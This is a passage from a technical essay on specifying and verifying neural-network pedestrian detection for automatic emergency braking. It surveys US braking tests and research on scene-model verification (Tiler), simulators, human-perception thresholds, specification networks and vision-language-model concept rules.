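|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | Adult | 10–60 | Day and dark |
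| Crossing from the left | Adult | 10–60 | Day |
| Crossing from behind parked vehicles | Child | 10–50 | Day |
| Standing in the car's path | Adult | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Walking along the path, away from the car | Adult | 10–65 | Day and dark |

Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux, tests in darkness allow at most 0.2 lux, and a separate regulation specifies the mannequins. Each pedestrian test begins four seconds before the projected collision, when a car travelling at 15 m/s is 60 m from a standing mannequin. With the braking figures used earlier, the detector would have 35.5 m, or about 2.4 seconds, to report the mannequin. The test doesn't examine the detector's output, so a car could pass with a camera, a radar or both.

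Two further tests check for needless braking. At 80 km/h, the car must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or when it drives between two parked vehicles. These tests rule out a system that brakes for everything, but neither involves a poster or any other object that looks like a person.

More broadly, the standard also requires the car to brake whenever a collision with "a pedestrian" is imminent at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. It defines "steel trench plate" and "pedestrian test mannequin", but not "pedestrian".

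Carmakers don't have to comply yet. The deadline for most of them is September 2029, and on 24 November 2026 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, proposed moving it to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, says that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. The rule also faces a court challenge. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, published by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reported that the case had been on hold since February 2025.

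### Where the undefined concept returns

One objection is that these methods only move the undefined concept somewhere else. A perception contract for braking depends on whether a pedestrian is really there. A simulator's labels depend on which three-dimensional figures its makers called pedestrians, and the US tests depend on the mannequins used. A car that brakes for both mannequins but never for a wheelchair user could pass every pedestrian test in the table.

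On a test track or in a simulator, the correct answer doesn't have to come from the image. Test engineers know that a mannequin is 20 m ahead because they put it there, and a simulator stores every figure's position. Either way, it's possible to check whether the car stopped in time without a formula over pixels. The distance requirement also makes some hard distinctions unnecessary. For example, datasets differ on whether a wheelchair user is a pedestrian or a rider, but the car has to stop for both.

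This reply is convincing for the scenes that somebody has set up, but much less so for others. The US tests exclude some of the hardest conditions, including rain, fog and driving towards a low sun. Yet Li, Yang and colleagues had found that a low sun could endanger a camera-guided landing, and Miao and colleagues report larger perception errors in rain and fog.

Replacing "pedestrian" with "object" doesn't fully remove the problem either. A car should brake hard for a child but not for a drifting plastic bag, and both are objects in its path. A specification that only forbids collisions can require braking for both. If it also forbids needless braking, it must define which objects are worth braking for. The stricter the limit on needless braking, the more it depends on the distinctions the distance formula was meant to avoid.

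## Defining the right answer by a scene model, by people or by another network

A car that must brake for a child but not for a plastic bag needs a detector that can tell them apart, so engineers still need a specification for the detector itself. The specification has to determine the right answer even for images that nobody has labelled. Researchers have tried to derive that answer from a mathematical model of the scene, experiments on what people can see, and a second neural network.

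### Working forwards from the scene

Working out from an image what was in front of the camera is hard. Computing the image from a description of the scene is much easier, and Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, build a specification on this. It has three parts:

- a set of scene states, covering every situation of interest;
- an observation process, which gives the images a camera could record of each state;
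- a function that reads the correct answer off the state.

Together these determine the correct answer for every image that the modelled scenes can produce. If two states produce the same image but have different correct answers, the network's error is measured against the answer further from its output. For example, if a person and a life-size poster could produce identical images, any yes-or-no pedestrian detector would be wrong about one of them, so no such detector could meet the specification.

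Yang and Rinard's example avoids such problems. A camera looks along a straight road, and a network estimates the camera's position from a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels. The scene state consists of two numbers, the camera's sideways offset from the centre line and its viewing angle. Everything else is fixed, including the road's width, the brightness of the painted lines and the black sky. The value of every pixel can be calculated from the state by geometry, and the correct answer for an image is the state that produced it.

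The camera can be in infinitely many positions, so a program can't check them one at a time. Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, checks them in groups:

1. Divide the scene states into small rectangles, called tiles.
2. For each tile, find the lowest and highest correct answer.
3. Find the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take within the tile.
4. Use a neural network verifier to bound the network's output over all images within those pixel limits.
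5. Compare the bounds on the output with the bounds on the correct answer.

Suppose the true offset in one tile lies between 10.0 and 10.1, and the verifier shows that the network's output lies between 9.6 and 10.4. The largest possible error is then 0.5, with a true offset of 10.1 and an output of 9.6. The fourth step uses the same kind of solver as a local robustness proof, but takes the correct answers from the scene model instead of a reference label.

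The offset ranged over 80 units, or about 4 metres, and the angle over 120 degrees. This range was divided into 960,000 tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, and the solver took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units (about 63 cm), which is 15.8% of the range, and that the angle error never exceeds 7.13 degrees. For 99% of the scene states, the offset error is below 3.3% of the range. When Yang and Rinard sampled camera positions, they found an actual offset error of 9.12 units, so most of the 12.66-unit bound reflects a real weakness in the network.

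This proof of correctness needed no hand-labelled images, but it depends on the scene model being complete. A photograph of a real road with a shadow across it may not match any state in the model. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether their model could produce a given image. A program can check whether the image falls within some tile's pixel limits, and if it does, the network's output is at least close to one that the proof covers.

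The number of tiles is the main obstacle to using the method on street scenes. If the camera's height could also vary, and Tiler divided it into 1,000 steps, the same computer would need about 15,000 hours, or 625 days. A fourth variable with 1,000 steps would increase this to about 1,700 years. Describing a single pedestrian takes many more variables, for position, height, clothing and the angle of every joint. Larger tiles don't help much, because they loosen the bounds and make each tile harder to solve. In the road example, the total solving time rose again once the tiles were wider than 0.2.

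### Simulators and learned image generators

Nobody can write the observation process for a busy street as a few lines of geometry, but driving simulators already turn descriptions of streets into images. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, propose to include the simulator in the verification problem. If g is the simulator and p is the perception component, the requirement is

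for every scene state s, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

The perception component must recover the scene state from the simulated image with an error of at most ε. Engineers can leave out facts that don't matter for driving, such as decoration. Under this specification, "pedestrian" means whatever the simulator draws when its settings include a pedestrian.

A verifier needs the simulator as a logical formula, which is difficult because a realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of variables. The paper's only example uses black-and-white images with obstacles one pixel wide, and the network must raise an alert exactly when an obstacle is in the bottom half of the image. That task has a simple formal definition even without a simulator. The paper leaves experimental results to a later version.

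A neural network trained to imitate the simulator is easier to verify, because verifiers already accept neural networks. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) trained such a network on 10,000 simulated images of a lane marking. It takes the car's distance from the marking and its angle, and produces a 16 by 16 pixel image. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the specification allows an error of 0.25 m. In 208 hours of computation, the verifier proved the specification for 218 of 400 tiles (55%), found counterexamples in 56 and could not decide 126. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so engineers know where to collect more data.

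Serrano and colleagues then added gaps to the lane marking and let the generator learn an extra variable to represent them. Even with the permitted error doubled to 0.5 m, the verifier proved the bound for only 37% of the tiles. They describe their results as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", meaning the proofs hold only for images the generator can produce.

Better methods for computing the pixel limits could make the scenes more realistic. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes pixel limits that cover every image a camera could record over a continuous range of positions. Its scenes consist of many soft, coloured blobs called Gaussian splats, which are commonly used to reconstruct real places from photographs. The method is 2 to 14 times as fast as the only earlier one, which worked on scenes built from flat surfaces. It speeds up the third step of Tiler, but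 someone still has to decide which blobs make up a pedestrian.

### What people can still see

For many tasks, the only available authority on what an image shows is a person looking at it. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) therefore require that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the machine's. They measure how large a change people tolerate and require the network to tolerate the same, whereas local robustness leaves engineers to choose the size of the change.

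They first needed a scale for changes as different as frost and blur. The settings of an image editor won't do, because extra brightness can reveal an object in a dark image and hide one in a bright image. Their measure of visual change is

Δᵥ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 − VIF otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of how much of the original image's information remains in the altered one. It equals 1 for a perfect copy and falls towards 0 as the image degrades, so Δᵥ runs from 0 to 1.

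Two kinds of requirement use this scale. Correctness-preservation requires the component to be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals, as long as Δᵥ stays below a threshold. Checking this requires reference labels. Prediction-preservation requires the component to keep its original answers as often as it does under the slightest changes. It needs no labels because it only compares the component's answers with each other.

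Hu and colleagues set each threshold at the point where people's performance drops significantly. To find these points, they showed images to about 2,000 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, giving 80,000 answers in total. The experiment covered eight transformations, including frost, blur, brightness and contrast, which they had selected with a checklist of hazards for computer vision.

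For frost, the thresholds were 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for prediction, so people coped with heavy frost. For changes in contrast, they were 0.77 and 0.28, so individual answers started to change long before overall accuracy fell. This can happen when new mistakes and new correct answers balance out.

Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, though the margins were often small. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, correctly classified 99.53% of the original images and 99.08% of those with noise added within the range that people tolerate. Several classifiers slightly exceeded the target for prediction-preservation on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. The classifiers' training had not covered the full range of changes that people tolerate, so their failure is weak evidence about whether a purpose-built system could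 pass.

Passing would not prove that a property holds for every frosted image either, because the method draws random samples of images, alters them and estimates two averages. A classifier could also pass if it stopped recognising one kind of car in the frost but did better on other images.

Prediction-preservation also shares a weakness with local robustness, because a detector that makes the same mistake before and after the change satisfies both. The thresholds are specific to a task and a collection of images. For CIFAR-10's small, blurry photographs, the frost threshold for correctness was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A carmaker would therefore need a new experiment for pedestrian detection, and perhaps another for each type of camera.

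### A second network inside the formula

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a neural network supply the undefined concept. In their example, a network f takes a camera image and outputs a steering command, and it has to slow the car down when a stop sign appears. They train a second network g only to recognise stop signs, and write

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

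Here g is the specification network, which for emergency braking would be a pedestrian detector. The verifier translates f and g into constraints and searches for an image x on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs anything but "decelerate". If no such image exists, the property holds for every image, including unlabelled ones.

Xie and colleagues adapted the verifier Marabou to handle several networks at once and tried it on small classifiers. One property required the classifier to output a given class whenever a specification network recognised that class. Marabou proved this for every classifier tested on German traffic signs, using images of 16 by 16 pixels. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution explains the success on traffic signs. The networks were also tiny, with 36 hidden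 neurons in the traffic-sign classifiers and 15 in their specification networks.

A specification network can also describe which images are realistic. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and restricted the property to images that the autoencoder reconstructs well. This restriction made the counterexamples for digits, which had looked like random noise, much more like real digits and therefore more useful for finding faults.

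The objection to the is_ped formula also applies here, because nobody has verified g, and the requirement doesn't cover any stop sign that g misses. If g always output "no", the property would be true for every f. When the verifier finds a counterexample, a person has to look at the image to see which network is wrong. If both networks were trained on the same data, they may make the same mistakes, so Xie and colleagues recommend different training data and preferably a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or testing organisations could provide reference networks. All manufacturers would then have the same standard, though it might not be correct.

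In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) examined a network from Audi that computes where a car should drive next. They attached a small classifier to one of its last layers and trained it to recognise images in which the road bends right. They could then prove, under certain conditions, that the network never directs the car far to the left on such a road, but they couldn't prove that it never directs the car straight ahead.

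The proof assumes that the added classifier is always right. If it isn't, the dangerous cases are images of right-hand bends that the classifier rejects, because the proof doesn't cover them. When such images occur with probability γ, Cheng and colleagues claim only a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, and only if the network behaves safely on all the training images. If one image in a hundred is a missed bend, the guarantee is 99%. Estimating γ requires images with known answers, so the proof again depends on labelled data.

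False alarms are less serious here, since they only make the network meet the requirement on extra images. But if a specification network for emergency braking were trained to output "yes" whenever it is uncertain, it would require the car to brake for posters and postboxes.

Cheng and colleagues also could not recognise some concepts from the same late layers. Their classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes, for example, did about as well as chance. They suggest that the network had already discarded this information because the driving task didn't require it.

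### Concepts from vision-language models

Training a new network for every concept takes a lot of work, and vision-language models already connect images with a great many words. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use one such model, OpenAI's CLIP, to give meaning to the words in a specification. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of 512 numbers, and its training makes the lists for an image and its caption point in similar directions. To represent "metallic", the researchers average the lists for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The formula metallic > ears is true of an image if its list is closer in direction to "metallic" than to "ears".

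A typical specification in their language is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

so a network that outputs "truck" should have found more evidence of wheels than of ears. Running a verifier on all of CLIP would be very slow. Mangal and colleagues instead learned a linear map from the internal representation of the network under test, a ResNet18 classifier with ten classes, to CLIP's representation. The verifier then has to analyse only the map and the classifier's last layer, which takes seconds.

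Mangal and colleagues searched regions that contained the internal values of many real images, and found that the properties held "only in small regions", much like local robustness. Some regions where every property held contained a single point. Many of the violations came from combinations of internal values that probably don't correspond to any real image, and the researchers call formally excluding these combinations an open challenge.

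Using the linear map also weakens the specification. In one example, CLIP correctly recognised a plane, but ResNet18 classified it as a ship. When the researchers passed ResNet18's representation through the map, CLIP's classifier also labelled it a ship. The network under test partly defines the concepts, as it does with activation patterns, so a network that represents a plane as a ship can satisfy the rules for ships. The rules are better suited to checking whether a network's answer fits its internal representation than whether the answer is true.

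Later work with these models has moved from proofs towards testing and monitoring. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) evaluate 324 concept comparisons for each new image and flag the image if the results look more like those for past mistakes than those for past successes. This detected misclassifications and deliberately manipulated images with about 80% accuracy, which is useful as a warning but far from a guarantee. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) describes a monitor that takes objects and their spatial relations from a vision-language model and uses temporal logic to check how they change over a video. It also proposes using image generators to produce test images from requirements written in ordinary language.

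With a monitor of this kind, engineers could write "pedestrian" in a formula and use the model to determine when it applies. But vision-language models sometimes report things that aren't in the image. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) treats these hallucinations as a potential safety threat and offers a repeatable way to measure them before engineers choose a model. The question of who verifies the specification network therefore applies to these much larger models too.

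### Rules mined from data

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's third proposal was specification mining, in which an algorithm infers a specification from data. A specification network is an extreme case, because training compresses thousands of labels into a function that a verifier can use but people can't read. The frost thresholds are at the other extreme, since each is a single readable number that an algorithm extracted from human answers.

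Mangal and colleagues' concept rules fall between these approaches. Their images came with annotations for 18 attributes, such as wheels, ears and wings. A program counted an attribute as relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of that class's training images. It then paired every relevant attribute with every irrelevant one, which gave 72 rules for trucks and 522 overall. For verification, the researchers kept only the rules that held on more than 95% of the training images. They expect human experts to write the rules in practice.

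The same procedure would probably produce the rule "if the answer is 'pedestrian', then legs > wheels" for a pedestrian detector. In a dataset where nearly everyone walks, the rule would pass the 95% test. A detector that correctly reported a wheelchair user as a pedestrian could then violate its specification. An engineer who reads the rule can spot the mistake and delete the rule. If a specification network had learned the same rule, the engineer would have to find the mistake by testing the network on pictures of wheelchair users.
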